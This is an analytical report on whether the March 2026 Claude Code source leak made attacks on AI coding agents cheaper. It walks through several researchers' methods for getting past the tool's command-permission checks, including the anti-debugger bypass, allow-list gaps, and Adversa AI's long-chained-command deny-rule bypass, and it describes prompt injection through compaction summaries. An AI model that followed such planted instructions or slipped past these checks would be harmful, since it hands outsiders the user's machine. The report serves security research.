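# Does exposed vendor code make attacks on AI tools easier? Evidence on the cost of attacker reconnaissance

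## How source code enters the cost of an attack

Source code is the text developers write to create a program. Many software vendors keep theirs private, and two events in 2026 made people ask how much this protects them. In March, the AI company Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its AI programming tool. *Open by Default After AI* (Kimmich and John, 2026) recounts that in early May the health body NHS England reportedly told its teams to close several hundred public code repositories because AI had become so quick at finding flaws. Does source code that outsiders can read lower the cost of an attack, and do more attacks follow when it does?

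A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone break a security rule, and an exploit is a working method of using it. Disclosed vulnerabilities usually get a public identifier, called a CVE. Before writing an exploit, an attacker has to learn how the target works and where it may be weak, which is called reconnaissance. Exposed code is a vendor's internal source code that outsiders can read, whether the vendor published it on purpose, leaked it by accident or lost it to theft. After the March leak, people at security firms argued that exposed code had made reconnaissance far easier.

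### The parts of an AI coding tool

Claude Code is a coding agent, a product that lets a language model read and edit a project's files and run commands on the user's computer. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) compares the source code of eleven such products and defines an agent as a model plus a harness.

The model consists of its weights, the billions of numbers that training produced. In a commercial product like Claude Code, the vendor keeps the weights on its servers, along with the software that receives requests, checks accounts and sends back the model's output, and users don't get a copy of either.

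The harness is the ordinary software around the model, and much of it runs on the user's own machine. Barbaste and colleagues divide it into seven subsystems: the loop that alternates between thinking and acting, the connection to the model, the tools, memory, safety and permissions, the coordination of sub-agents, and extensions. Attackers care most about the permission check, where the harness allows a command, refuses it or asks the user. In the manual mode described in Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the tool asks before each file edit and shell command. In the automatic mode, a classifier reviews most actions in the background and blocks the risky ones. Because the tool can run any command its user can, a mistake in the permission check can give an outsider the user's powers.

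The last part is the system prompt, the standing instructions that set the model's role and limits. *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (2026) explains that the harness sends this prompt to the model with every request. Much of its text is therefore stored in the harness. The prompt was not well protected even before the leak. *Just Ask* (2026) reports that Claude Code disclosed it in full two months earlier when asked for it.

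A leak of the tool's source code exposes the harness and any prompt text in it, but not the weights or the server software. The March leak was of this kind. It covered around 500,000 lines of code, and Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that it involved no sensitive customer data or credentials.

Harnesses with readable source code are also common in this market. Seven of the eleven systems that Barbaste and colleagues studied are open source. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) notes that OpenAI's Codex CLI, a direct competitor of Claude Code, is open source too. To study Claude Code, Barbaste and colleagues had to use a snapshot circulating online.

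### What an attacker can see

Even when a vendor publishes nothing, an attacker can see something, and how much a leak adds depends on what was visible before.

An attacker with the lowest level of access has only the running product. They can feed it inputs and watch what happens, which is called black-box searching. One common technique is fuzzing, where a program generates many odd inputs to find one that breaks something. The British government's guidance of 14 May 2026, *AI, open code and vulnerability risk in the public sector*, lists probing, fuzzing and analysis of compiled programs among the ways attackers already find weaknesses without source code.

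The next level is a copy of the program in a form meant for machines. Some vendors ship compiled code, which has been translated into instructions for the processor. Others ship minified code, which runs normally but is hard for people to read because the names are shortened and the spacing is removed. Everyone who installed Claude Code already had a minified copy. A patient reader can learn a lot from it, because it has to contain the rules, lists of blocked commands and messages that the program needs to run. Language models can also do much of the tedious work of making such code readable again.

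The next level is readable source, with the original names and file structure. Searching for flaws with access to the source is called white-box searching. The March leak gave outsiders this access through a source map, a debugging file that links minified code to the original source and may contain that source in full. *Inside Claude Code*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, compares the source map to a translation key.

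Source code is even more useful to an attacker when it comes with comments and history. Comments are notes developers leave for each other, and they can record why a check exists or which attack it is meant to stop. The history shows every past change, including fixes, which reveal where flaws used to be. A source map can contain comments but not history.

The highest level is the vendor's private list of known flaws. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, records that attackers may try to get into closed vulnerability databases and may target companies that research flaws, since flaws are usually discovered some time before they are published. An attacker who steals such a list, as intruders did at the network-equipment maker F5, can skip most of the search. People often mention such thefts alongside source-code leaks, though a list of flaws saves an attacker much more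 work than the code does.

### The stages of an attack

The best-known description of an attack as a series of stages is *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, by Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin of the defence company Lockheed Martin. It lists seven stages: reconnaissance, weaponization, delivery, exploitation, installation, command and control, and actions on objectives. They had in mind spies breaking into particular organisations, so by reconnaissance they mostly meant researching the victim, for example by collecting staff email addresses from conference websites. They did not list the search for a new flaw as a separate stage.

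An attack on a software product can usefully be divided into five stages: reconnaissance, finding a flaw, writing the exploit, delivering it, and profiting. Suppose a thief wants the access keys that developers keep on their computers. The thief first studies how a coding agent handles commands, then looks for a case that the permission check gets wrong. Next, the thief has to turn that mistake into an exploit that works reliably on other people's machines. The exploit then has to reach the victims' agents, often through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material that an AI system reads so that the system follows them as if its user had given them. Finally, the thief has to use or sell the keys before their owners cancel them.

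Reading the harness's source code helps a lot with the first two of these jobs and somewhat with the exploit. It does very little to get a poisoned file in front of a thousand developers, and it doesn't help find a buyer for stolen keys. These limits matter because an attack has to succeed at every stage, so blocking any one stage stops the attempt. Hutchins and colleagues based their whole approach to defence on this, though they expected determined attackers to try again.

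### The reconnaissance argument

Zhou (2026) stated the case for alarm most strongly. In *Claude Code Source Leak*, written on the day of the leak for Straiker, a company that sells security products for AI agents, Zhou concluded that "the attack research cost collapsed overnight". Zhou also conceded that the minified program was already open to anyone willing to put in some effort, so the claim is that the leak made the research easier, not that it made the research possible. Vishal Agarwal of Averlon similarly argued, in eSecurity Planet's *Claude Code Leak Exposes AI Supply Chain Threats*, that attackers can study how an agent interprets context and makes decisions once its internals are public.

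To get from there to a warning about attacks takes two premises:

1. Exposed code makes flaws cheaper to find.
2. Cheaper finding produces more attacks, or worse ones.

Whether exposed code makes flaws easier to find and whether easier finding leads to attacks are separate questions that need different evidence. To test the first, researchers can give equally skilled searchers the same program, some with the source code and some without, and compare the time or money they spend. Attack counts would not settle this question, because vendors learn of many flaws and fix them before anyone misuses them. The second question requires records of what criminals and spies do, ideally from before and after the code became readable. A laboratory experiment cannot answer it, because the participants don't have the incentives of real attackers.

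Sources disagree about how much access to source code reduces the effort of finding flaws. Zhou, of Straiker, described a collapse in that effort. The British government judged in *AI, open code and vulnerability risk in the public sector* that publishing source code "can modestly reduce attacker uncertainty" and speed up analysis, and that AI may increase this advantage. It considered the flaws themselves and slow repairs a greater danger. Neither document measures the reduction, and both sources have an interest in the question, since Straiker sells protection and the government was defending its own policy of open code.

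An older paper, *Increased security through open source* by Hoepman and Jacobs, helps distinguish the two premises. Hoepman and Jacobs define a system's security by the number and severity of its vulnerabilities, its exposure as the likelihood of a successful attack (a different sense from the one in "exposed code"), and its risk as that likelihood combined with the damage. Opening the source adds no new bugs, so security in their sense stays the same on the day of a leak. They do expect successful attacks to become more likely in the short term, because existing bugs become more visible. That expectation includes the second premise, which they do not argue for separately at this point in the paper.

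Good evidence on the whole subject is scarce. Reviewers at the University of Greenwich screened 14,561 academic records for *A study of cybersecurity literature on open-source software and AI*, which the British government department DCMS commissioned, and found 43 that met their criteria. Their topic was much wider than leaked code.

### When an attack pays

A simple decision rule shows how a fall in the cost of finding flaws could lead to more attacks, and also how it could fail to. An attacker who wants money should go ahead if

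expected revenue > R + D + n·c

where R is the cost of finding the flaw (reconnaissance included), D is the cost of writing the exploit, n is the number of victims and c is the cost of delivering the attack to each one.

The rule follows from a toy model in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025), which uses it to explain why criminals attack only some software. In the model, the value of an attack is the profit per victim times the number of victims (n), minus the cost of finding the flaw (R) and building the exploit (D). If each victim brings in v on average and costs c to reach, the value is n(v − c) − (R + D). This is positive exactly when the expected revenue, n·v, is greater than R + D + n·c.

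Exposed code mainly lowers R, the cost of reconnaissance. Suppose, hypothetically, that finding a flaw costs $5,000 while the code is private and $1,000 once it is readable. In both cases, writing the exploit costs $5,000, and delivering it to 1,000 victims at $5 each costs another $5,000. Exposing the code then lowers the total from $15,000 to $11,000.

| Expected revenue | Result with private code | Result with exposed code | Does the decision change? |
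|---|---|---|---|
| $8,000 | loss of $7,000 | loss of $3,000 | No, the attack never pays |
| $12,000 | loss of $3,000 | profit of $1,000 | Yes |
| $50,000 | profit of $35,000 | profit of $39,000 | No, the attack always paid |

The cost of finding the flaw has dropped by 80%, but the cost of the attack has dropped by only about 27%. This changes an attacker's decision only for attacks with expected revenue between $11,000 and $15,000. If many possible attacks fall in that range, a leak could cause a large increase in attacks, but if hardly any do, the number would stay about the same despite the large saving in research. The outcome depends on victims and on markets for stolen goods, so reading the leaked code cannot settle it.

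The same saving takes about 40% off the total cost of an attack on a single victim, but less than 7% off an attack on 10,000 victims at $5 each, because delivery then costs $50,000. On these assumptions, exposed code makes the most difference to attacks on a few chosen targets, or to attacks that cost almost nothing to spread. Costs per victim can decide whether a mass attack is worthwhile. Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, give the example of guessing bank passwords from the names of people's dogs. This would work now and then, but finding out the names of a million users' dogs would cost far more than the information is worth.

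Readable source may also lower D, because someone who can read a check needs fewer attempts to get past it. A saving in D has the same effect on the total as a saving in R. The rule also leaves out motives other than money. Carlini and colleagues list curiosity, ideology, disruption, the theft of trade secrets and national security. For a spy agency, revenue would have to be replaced with the target's value to the agency, and an agency with a large budget may well have paid the higher price for the flaw anyway.

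A bigger omission is that most attackers already have exploits that work. *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model* (Allodi, Massacci and Williams, 2021) describes an attacker who owns a set of exploits and must pay a large fixed cost to add another. The new exploit earns extra money only if it reaches machines that the old ones could not. A second flaw in the same version of the same program reaches no new machines, so a mass attacker has little reason to build an exploit for it, however easy it was to find. Data from two million attack signatures recorded by the security company Symantec supported the model's predictions. The paper's sample entries involve flaws from the 2000s, so the results may differ for coding agents. In the model, attackers delay adding exploits because of the large fixed cost, so anything that reduces that cost should shorten the delay.

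### Kerckhoffs and Shannon

People who think a leak should not matter often cite a principle from cryptography. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist, published a list of requirements for military ciphers. One was that a cipher must stay secure even if the enemy learns its method, as long as the key, a short secret shared by the correspondents, stays safe. An army can change a key much more easily than it can replace its whole cipher system. Relying on the enemy's ignorance of the design is called security through obscurity, usually as a criticism.

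The American mathematician Claude Shannon put the same idea into his theory of ciphers in 1949. *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* assumed that "the enemy knows the system being used", which people now call Shannon's maxim. Shannon had two answers to the objection that real codebreakers often do not know the system.

Shannon's first answer was that the enemy's ignorance of the system can count as part of the key. If the enemy does not know which of three types of cipher is in use, and the types have similar numbers of keys, the search takes about three times as long. By comparison, scrambling the alphabet gives around 4 × 10^26 possible keys. Hiding the design therefore adds some security, but very little compared with a good key. Shannon's other answer was that assuming the enemy knows the system is "pessimistic and hence safe, but in the long run realistic", because an enemy will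 find it out eventually.

Kerckhoffs's principle does not fit software neatly. Hoepman and Jacobs note that a system's design and its implementation were almost the same thing in Kerckhoffs's day, whereas today's source code will continue to contain bugs however hard people look for them. A program also has no key that, if kept secret, makes all its bugs harmless. They report that academics disagree about whether the principle covers source code as well as designs, but their own answer is "absolutely!"

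Kerckhoffs and Shannon were giving rules to designers. A designer who follows them assumes that reconnaissance takes the attacker no effort, then checks whether the system is still secure. This is a sensible way to build a permission check, but it does not predict how many people will attack it. These rules also do not show that a particular leak is harmless, because the vendor may not have followed them.

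According to Allodi and colleagues, much security modelling reads such a rule as a forecast and assumes that an attacker will eventually use any available vulnerability. But the earlier studies they cite found that attacks on the web used about 100 of the 50,000 vulnerabilities in public databases.

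## A flaw found in Claude Code before its source leaked

Before March 2026, people looking for flaws in Claude Code usually had to work from the minified program. In October 2025, an engineer at the security firm SpecterOps found a serious flaw this way in about an evening. *An Evening with Claude (Code)* (Chester, 2025) describes the search step by step, including the dead ends. This account is a useful baseline because a leak can only save attackers work they would otherwise have had to do.

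### What outsiders could already read

The baseline is imperfect because Anthropic had exposed the source before. Fortune reported that in February 2025 an early version of Claude Code revealed its original code, including how the tool connected to Anthropic's internal systems. As in March 2026, the cause was a source map in the published package. Anthropic withdrew it, but people had already copied the code. On the programmers' forum Hacker News, one reader reported extracting the source, and another had given it to Claude and was asking questions about it. CodePawl (2026), in *Claude Code source code leaked again via npm source map*, adds that someone recovered the map from a text editor's undo history. CodePawl also lists a leak around September 2025 but gives almost no details. Savchenko, in *Claude Code's Source Didn't Leak. It Was Already Public for Years*, counts only the leaks of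 February 2025 and March 2026.

In a notice dated 10 March, Anthropic (2025) asked GitHub, a site where developers share code, to take down a coding assistant called OpenAGI. Its maker had built it from code extracted from the official Claude Code package and removed the login requirement. GitHub applied the notice to a network of 15 repositories.

Other people were rebuilding readable code from the minified program. The developer Geoffrey Huntley (ghuntley) had a language model do this and put the result on GitHub on 1 March 2025. His post, *Yes, Claude Code can decompile itself. Here's the source code*, called language models "shockingly good at deobfuscation", which means making scrambled code readable. A catalogue entry for the project, *claude-code-source-code-deobfuscation* (ghuntley, 2025), shows that the repository was last changed less than ten hours after it was created, which gives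 some idea of the effort. Other users copied it 228 times. A reconstruction like this is less useful than the real source, because the model has to guess the names and cannot recover the developers' comments.

Even without a reconstruction, revealing text could be read from the minified file. In 2026 Savchenko took under two seconds to extract nearly 148,000 pieces of plain text from it, including system prompts and tool descriptions. Savchenko sells software that scrambles code more thoroughly, so has a reason to call minification weak. Savchenko also found no protection against tampering, although people who worked on the program in 2025 encountered some. In the September talk *I was 40+ years old when Claude hacked itself*, Zechner (2025) demonstrated a script that removed the program's defence against debuggers, which are tools for pausing a running program and inspecting it.

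### Chester's search

A client had asked SpecterOps to explore the risks of MCP servers. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard way to connect AI tools to outside data and services. Chester wanted to know whether an attacker's remote server could trigger commands on a Claude Code user's computer. To do this, he needed a harmful command that the permission check would allow without asking the user.

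He had expected the source to be open. When it wasn't, he looked for what others had written and found a blog post by Dave Schumaker about the source map in an early release. He also found an article by Elad Beber, published by his employer, the security company Cymulate, about a flaw that Anthropic had since fixed. Both gave him a starting point, but the program had changed a lot by version 2.0.25, the latest at the time, so he decided to start again from the installed copy.

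The program came as one large file that was hard to read. Chester ran it through WebCrack, a public tool that unpacks and tidies such files, which made it smaller but left it badly mangled. When he attached a debugger, the program shut itself down. He found the code that caused this and bypassed it. He took its presence as a sign that Anthropic had something worth protecting.

He looked for things he might recognise instead of reading the whole file, and soon noticed a list of text patterns like the one in Beber's article. The harness used these patterns to pick out harmless commands that could run without the user's approval. Chester reasoned that a harmful command might get through if it matched one of the patterns, so he began asking the live model to run candidates. He spent "a good few hours" on this without success. Each guess was slow to test because he had to prompt the model and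 wait for it to respond.

While doing this, Chester watched the program's network traffic and saw that the harness sent some of the commands to a smaller Claude model, with instructions to identify the basic command and flag any attempt to hide another command inside it. When a check blocked an attempt, the harness also reported that check's number to Anthropic, so he cut off that connection.

Chester's search sped up when he looked for other places where the program used the list. He found more patterns there, paused the program at that point and traced which functions had led to it. One of these functions took a single input, the command that the model had proposed. Chester found that he could call this function himself, which let him submit a command to the permission check without involving the model.

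Chester could now test his guesses quickly, but to stop guessing he had to read the code for the checks. He gave the functions sensible names and worked out how each of 19 built-in tools got permission to act. This led him to a table of approved commands and the arguments each could take. One was a standard text-editing command that accepts short instructions written in its own small language, which Chester knew immediately would be hard to validate.

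The flaw was weak validation of that command's arguments. The harness checked the editing instructions against a handful of dangerous patterns, but these missed some instructions that could read or write files. An attacker could therefore write files anywhere the user could, and Chester showed that this was enough to run commands on the computer. Combined with prompt injection, for example through text on a web page, the flaw would have let an outsider take over the user's machine.

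Chester emailed Anthropic on 24 October and got automatic replies directing him to HackerOne, a platform for reporting flaws. He reached an internal team on 28 October, and Anthropic released the fix in version 2.0.31 on 31 October. The flaw's official record, MITRE's *CVE-2025-64755* (2025), includes a note dated 24 November from the American cybersecurity agency CISA, which rates the technical impact as "total" and exploitation as "none".

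### What readable source would have saved

Chester gives a duration only for the guessing, which took hours, so any division of the evening is approximate. With readable source, he would not have had to clean up the code with WebCrack, work around the debugger defence or rename functions. He would probably also have avoided most of the guessing. He spent those hours on one list of patterns because he didn't know there were other checks behind it, and he could have found them much sooner with the original file structure and names.

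The minified code was only partly responsible for the guessing. Chester stopped having to guess when he called the permission check directly. He did this with the minified program and could have tried it first, as anyone who had worked on Claude Code before would have known to do. Some of the hours therefore went into learning an unfamiliar program, and a second search by the same person would have taken less time even without a leak.

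Source code would have helped much less with the rest. Chester picked out the text-editing command because he knew from experience that small languages are hard to police. He then had to find an instruction that the patterns missed and turn it into a working demonstration. Source code also can't show how the smaller Claude model will judge a given command, because that model runs on a server and people have to test it live.

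For this flaw, readable source could have saved at most the evening spent finding it. If that evening were six hours of a specialist's time at $250 an hour, the search would have cost $1,500. In the earlier example, the search cost $5,000, and writing and delivering the exploit cost another $10,000. With a $1,500 search instead, the attack would cost $11,500, and exposed code that made the search free would cut that total by 13%. A less skilled attacker could save much more, because someone who could not have found the flaw in the minified program might have found it in readable source.

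### Other flaws found before the leak

Chester's flaw was one of many. Stack.watch's *Anthropic Claude Code* lists 21 CVEs for Claude Code and its editor extensions between 24 June 2025 and 20 March 2026, or about one every two weeks. It lists eight more from April and May 2026. Anthropic had fixed three of these eight in versions older than 2.1.88, the leaked version, so someone had found those three before the leak too.

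The finders who described their methods relied on the program's code to very different degrees. Beber, who used it the most, began with Huntley's reconstruction, then made his own clean copy with WebCrack and had Claude explain it. But his first discovery started with a guess based on another Anthropic product, where he had already found a faulty folder check. He suspected that the same developers might have repeated the mistake in Claude Code, and he found the faulty check there too. For his second flaw, he had Claude suggest inputs until one got past the approval step.

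In Embrace The Red's *Claude Code*, Johann Rehberger recounts noticing in ordinary use that certain commands ran without approval. He needed only to search the minified file for the name of one of them to find the full list. He then asked Claude which entries an attacker could abuse, and it identified several that could send data to an outside server.

RyotaK's (2026) *Pwning Claude Code in 8 Different Ways* also began with odd behavior in normal use, when a command ran without permission. RyotaK then found eight ways past the approval step, most of which used gaps in lists of forbidden arguments.

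Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026), of the security company Check Point, noticed in Anthropic's public documentation that a project's own settings file could make Claude Code run commands. They tested this and found that opening a malicious project could run an attacker's code with little or no warning. They then watched the network traffic and saw that the tool sent out the user's API key, a secret that gives access to a paid account, before the user had agreed to trust the project. *Caught in the Hook*, their report, describes no code reading. Readable source would have saved them little work, since they had already learned where to look from the documentation.

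| Finder | Identifier | Kind of flaw | Dates | Worked from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beber | CVE-2025-54794 | Faulty check on which folders are allowed | Public August 2025 | Cleaned-up program, a flaw in a sister product |
| Beber | CVE-2025-54795 | Weak validation of an approved command | Public August 2025 | Cleaned-up program, Claude's suggestions |
| Rehberger | CVE-2025-55284 | Approved commands that could send data out | Reported 26 May 2025, fixed 6 June | Text search of the minified file, Claude's suggestions |
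| Donenfeld and Vanunu | Advisory without a CVE | Project settings that ran commands | Reported 21 July 2025, fixed 26 August | Documentation and testing |
| Donenfeld and Vanunu | CVE-2025-59536 | Project settings that skipped the user's consent | Reported 3 September 2025, fixed 22 September | Documentation and testing |
| Donenfeld and Vanunu | CVE-2026-21852 | API key sent before the user trusted the project | Reported 28 October 2025, fixed 28 December | Documentation and network traffic |
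| RyotaK | CVE-2025-66032 | Eight ways past the approval step | Public December 2025 | Odd behaviour in use, the program's patterns |

Someone who had followed the public advisories would also have known where to look for new flaws without reading the source code. One of the eight flaws RyotaK found involved a text-editing command. Anthropic responded in version 1.0.93 by listing what was permitted instead of what was forbidden, but Chester got past the checks on that command in version 2.0.25. His article then advised other researchers to look at the new checks in the fixed version. In February 2026, OSV's *GHSA-mhg7-666j-cqg4* (2026) recorded another flaw in the handling of the same command.

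Outsiders could also study the fixes. In June 2025 Anthropic repaired a flaw in Claude Code's editor extensions that let a malicious website connect to them. The company did not make the repaired source easy to get, but Datadog Security Labs' *CVE-2025-52882* (2025) identified the change by downloading and unpacking the packages. An attacker can use the same method to learn about a flaw and then target people who haven't updated. Claude Code updates automatically, which leaves attackers less time to do this.

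### Failed searches and missing comparisons

Chester's evening shows that a skilled person could find a serious flaw without the leaked source. It is much weaker evidence of how long finding one usually takes, because people rarely write about the evenings when they found nothing. If ten people of Chester's ability had each spent an evening on the program and only one had succeeded, finding a flaw would have taken ten evenings of work on average, and readable source could have saved at most that much. Nobody knows how many attempts failed, and the 21 CVEs don't help because they record only successes.

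Finding a flaw without source also does not show that source would not have helped. With readable code, Chester might have finished in an hour, or found two more flaws the same evening. The flaws found before the leak may also be unrepresentative. People working from documentation and odd behaviour will tend to find flaws that show up there, while a flaw that depends on how several distant parts of the program interact could stay hidden until somebody can read those parts together.

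Public records don't contain enough detail to settle this. The advisories generally give a flaw's cause and the version that fixed it, but not how it was found. MITRE's record of the flaw Chester found lists how it was discovered as "UNKNOWN", although he had described this in detail. Comparing the number of flaws reported before and after March 2026 would not isolate the leak's effect either, because the product, its number of users and the AI models available to researchers were also changing.

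The exposure of February 2025 complicates the comparison further. Chester and Beber both began with material that other people had extracted or reconstructed from earlier versions, so their searches may have taken less effort than searching a program nobody had opened up before. Within about eight months, however, the program had changed so much that Chester set the old material aside, although the program still contained the list of patterns he recognised from Beber's article.

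## The Claude Code source leak of March 2026

On 31 March 2026, Anthropic published version 2.1.88 of Claude Code on npm, the public registry for JavaScript packages. The package included a 59.8 MB source map that the company had meant to keep internal, which exposed about 512,000 lines of original code in some 1,900 files. Security researcher Chaofan Shou had posted about it on X by about 4:23 UTC, according to VentureBeat.

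The leak came from a small packaging mistake. Trend Micro's *Weaponizing Trust Signals* explains that Anthropic's build tool makes source maps by default, and that the package's exclusion list did not cover them. Trend Micro describes the source code as embedded in the map, while Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* reports that the map pointed to a zip archive on Anthropic's cloud storage, though either would have exposed the same code.

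Anthropic called the leak "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach". *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Roy Paz of the security company LayerX, who thought someone had taken a shortcut around the normal release safeguards. Anthropic denied that anyone had bypassed them. If Anthropic is right, its normal safeguards did not prevent the release of a type of file that had already exposed Claude Code's source in February 2025.

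People copied the code to thousands of GitHub repositories within hours. SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability in Claude Code Emerges Days After Source Leak* reports that two programmers, Sigrid Jin and Yeachan Heo, recreated the tool in a few hours with ten AI agents. GitHub briefly removed more than 8,000 copies and adaptations after Anthropic sent it a copyright notice. Anthropic told VentureBeat that it had meant to target only one repository and its copies. That repository belonged to a network connected to Anthropic's own public Claude Code page, so the notice affected many more repositories than planned. Anthropic then withdrew the notice for all but the one repository it had named.

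The leaked code came from a single version of Claude Code and soon began to go out of date. Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026) lists seventeen releases between 1 and 17 April. The last, version 2.1.113, replaced the bundled JavaScript with a native binary, a program compiled for each type of computer. The changelog gives no reason for the switch. Compiled programs are usually harder to read than minified JavaScript, so the leaked source may have become more useful for studying the parts of Claude Code that stayed the same.

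### What the source map added

Much of what people found in the leaked code was already in the program that Anthropic distributed. Besides the plain text that Savchenko extracted, the 13 MB minified file contained the names of 837 telemetry events (usage records a program sends to its maker) and 504 environment variables (settings a program reads from the computer it runs on). According to Savchenko, the source map added the developers' comments and to-do notes, the original names and folders of 1,884 files, and details of unreleased features.

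The unreleased features got most of the attention. One was KAIROS, a mode in which Claude Code would keep working in the background without waiting for the user. The code could also send decoy tool descriptions to spoil the data of any competitor recording Claude Code's traffic to train its own model. The blogger alex000kim, who read the source on the day of the leak, thought that revealing these plans hurt Anthropic more than revealing the code, because the company can rewrite code but can't make its plans secret again.

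That harm is mostly commercial. Attackers can't steal developers' access keys through a feature that nobody is running yet. VentureBeat warns that attackers could study such features before Anthropic finishes their defences, but the code might change a lot before release.

The comments are more useful to an attacker. Some are very frank. One that alex000kim quotes gives the date and scale of an internal fault that was wasting about 250,000 requests a day. Others explain the numbered security checks that the harness runs on each shell command, of which alex000kim counts 23 and Zhou more than 25. According to one comment, a check exists because of a flaw found during a HackerOne review.

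Zhou writes that these comments "map the boundary of what Anthropic has already considered and patched". Someone searching for a new flaw could use them to skip ideas Anthropic has dealt with and to test the assumptions behind the rest. The minified program contains the same checks, but a reader has to work out the reasons for them.

### Zhou and Savchenko on the cost of reading the code

Zhou conceded that the program's text could already be extracted, but wrote that "the cost factor is now gone". The argument is that an agent has many parts outsiders can't observe, so attackers mostly try one prompt injection after another and see what works. With readable source, they can plan the attack instead.

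Zhou's first example involves compaction, the process that keeps long sessions within the limit on how much text a language model can take in at once. The harness discards some material and has the model summarise the rest. The source shows what each stage of compaction keeps. An attacker could use this to write a hidden instruction that is likely to survive into the summary, where the model might mistake it for something the user had said.

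The second example is the checks on shell commands. The harness uses three different parsers to break commands into their parts, and these give different results in unusual cases. Some checks can also approve a command early, so the later checks never run. Developers wrote in comments that such gaps had been exploitable, and Zhou suspected that more remained.

Zhou considered the combination the real danger. In Zhou's account, Anthropic built the permission system to catch a hostile model, but a model that has taken in a planted instruction still acts to help the user. It would propose commands that look reasonable to the user and that the permission system happens to miss.

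All of this is plausible, but Zhou deduced it from the code on the day of the leak and describes no test on a running copy. Whether the first attack would work also depends on what the model writes in its summary, which can't be determined by reading the harness. If extracting the text took only "some elbow grease", as Zhou put it, the leak saved attackers little work on that step. The comments are stronger evidence for Zhou's case, because they could not have been recovered from the minified file.

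Savchenko replied that the logic had been public since the product's launch. Minification makes files smaller and was never a security measure. It slows human readers, but Savchenko wrote that language models read minified code "like you read formatted code". To demonstrate this, Savchenko gave Claude its own harness in minified form, and Claude explained it. Savchenko acknowledged that comments and file names had been exposed but thought "leak" was misleading for the rest.

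This demonstration does not prove the claim, because explaining a file is much easier than finding a flaw in it. A fair comparison would have the same model search both versions for flaws on the same budget, and neither Straiker nor Savchenko tried this. Both also have a commercial interest in the question. Straiker benefits if people think attacks have become easier, and Savchenko, who sells a code scrambler called AfterPack, benefits if people think minified code is effectively public.

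They disagree less than their headlines suggest. Both accept that the logic was available before the leak but the comments were not, and both think that understanding Claude Code now takes little effort. They differ over whether it already took little effort on 30 March. If Savchenko is right that it did, the leak itself changed little.

Melissa Bischoping of the security company Tanium told SecurityWeek that the leaked code was "not a foolproof roadmap to exploitation" but did give meaningful insight into how the tool enforces permissions and resists abuse.

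### Adversa AI's finding

The best evidence that the leak made flaws easier to find came two days later from Adversa AI, a security company that tests AI systems. Its *Critical Claude Code vulnerability* (2026), published on 2 April, describes a flaw in the rules that users set for the permission check.

Claude Code lets users write three kinds of rule. An allow rule approves a command automatically, an ask rule makes Claude Code check with the user first, and a deny rule blocks the command. A company might use deny rules to stop Claude Code from running programs that send data over the internet.

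A single shell command can chain many smaller ones, and the harness normally checked each part against the user's rules. Above a fixed number of parts, it skipped these checks and asked the user for approval instead, even if the user's rules would have blocked one of the parts.

The leaked code shows how this came about. According to Adversa AI, an internal ticket numbered CC-643 records that checking every part of a complicated command made the interface freeze. To prevent this, the developers limited how many parts the harness would check. In a comment beside the limit, one of them wrote that legitimate users don't split commands that widely, and called asking the user a "safe default".

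That assumption was reasonable for commands that people type, but in a coding agent the language model writes the commands. A prompt injection in a project's files can lead it to write a very long one.

Adversa AI also found that Anthropic had already written a better parser, which checked the deny rules before giving up on a long command. This newer parser was in the same code, but Anthropic had not enabled it in the builds that customers received.

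To demonstrate the flaw, the researchers set a deny rule and asked Claude Code to run the forbidden command, and it refused. They then put the same command in a long chain. This time Claude Code warned that the command had too many parts to check individually and asked whether to proceed. If the user agreed, the forbidden command ran.

The flaw was serious, but less so than the headline suggests. Adversa AI's own summary rates it "High" rather than critical. A victim had to open the attacker's project, ask Claude Code to build it and approve the prompt. Adversa AI argues that automated systems often approve such prompts because no person is watching, though its published demonstration needed a person to approve the prompt. SecurityWeek reports that the model refused some of the more obviously malicious commands during testing.

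#### Which parts needed the leak

Outsiders could have learned about the limit without the leak, because the product displayed a message about it when an agent produced a long enough command. The message's wording must also have been in the minified file, since the program had to display it. Testing such a command with a deny rule in place would have shown that the rule no longer applied. RyotaK and Rehberger had both found flaws by following up odd behaviour of this sort.

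Finding the ticket and the developer's comment required the leak. Finding the better parser probably did too, because Anthropic had not enabled it in public builds. These details explain why the flaw existed and make Anthropic look worse, but an attacker can exploit it just as well without them.

The comment may still have led the researchers to the flaw, because it states an assumption about users that any reader could test. Adversa AI does not explain how it searched for the flaw. Its post gives the file name and line numbers from the original source, so its researchers must have read the leaked code at some point, and SC Media's *Claude Code vulnerable to prompt injection due to subcommand limit* places the discovery after the leak.

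The timing supports the first premise of the reconnaissance argument, that exposed code makes flaws easier to find. Any user could already trigger the prompt, but the flaw became widely known only once people could read the source, within two days of the leak. It is much less clear how much work the leak saved. Two days is longer than the evening Chester spent on the minified program, and Adversa AI's researchers may already have known Claude Code well.

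An attacker exploiting this flaw would also have had to persuade developers to download a malicious project, just as before 31 March.

#### The uncertain repair

On 4 April Adversa AI added a note that Anthropic had "seemingly fixed" the flaw with version 2.1.90. It pointed to a phrase in the release notes about deny rules weakening when the program failed to parse a command. In the full notes, which NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.90* reproduces, that phrase is part of a line about PowerShell, a command shell used mainly on Windows. Adversa AI's post is about the checks for Bash, a shell common on Linux and Macs.

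The dates are also odd, because Anthropic lists version 2.1.90 under 1 April, the day before Adversa AI published. Anthropic may have fixed both sets of checks and mentioned only one, or Adversa AI may have matched its flaw to the wrong line.

Version 2.1.98, released on 9 April, contains fixes that seem closer to the flaw Adversa AI reported. One stopped compound Bash commands from skipping prompts that should have been mandatory in certain modes. Another restored deny rules that, for some chained commands, had prompted the user instead of blocking the command. Neither description matches the reported flaw exactly, so it is uncertain which version fixed it.

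### What criminals did

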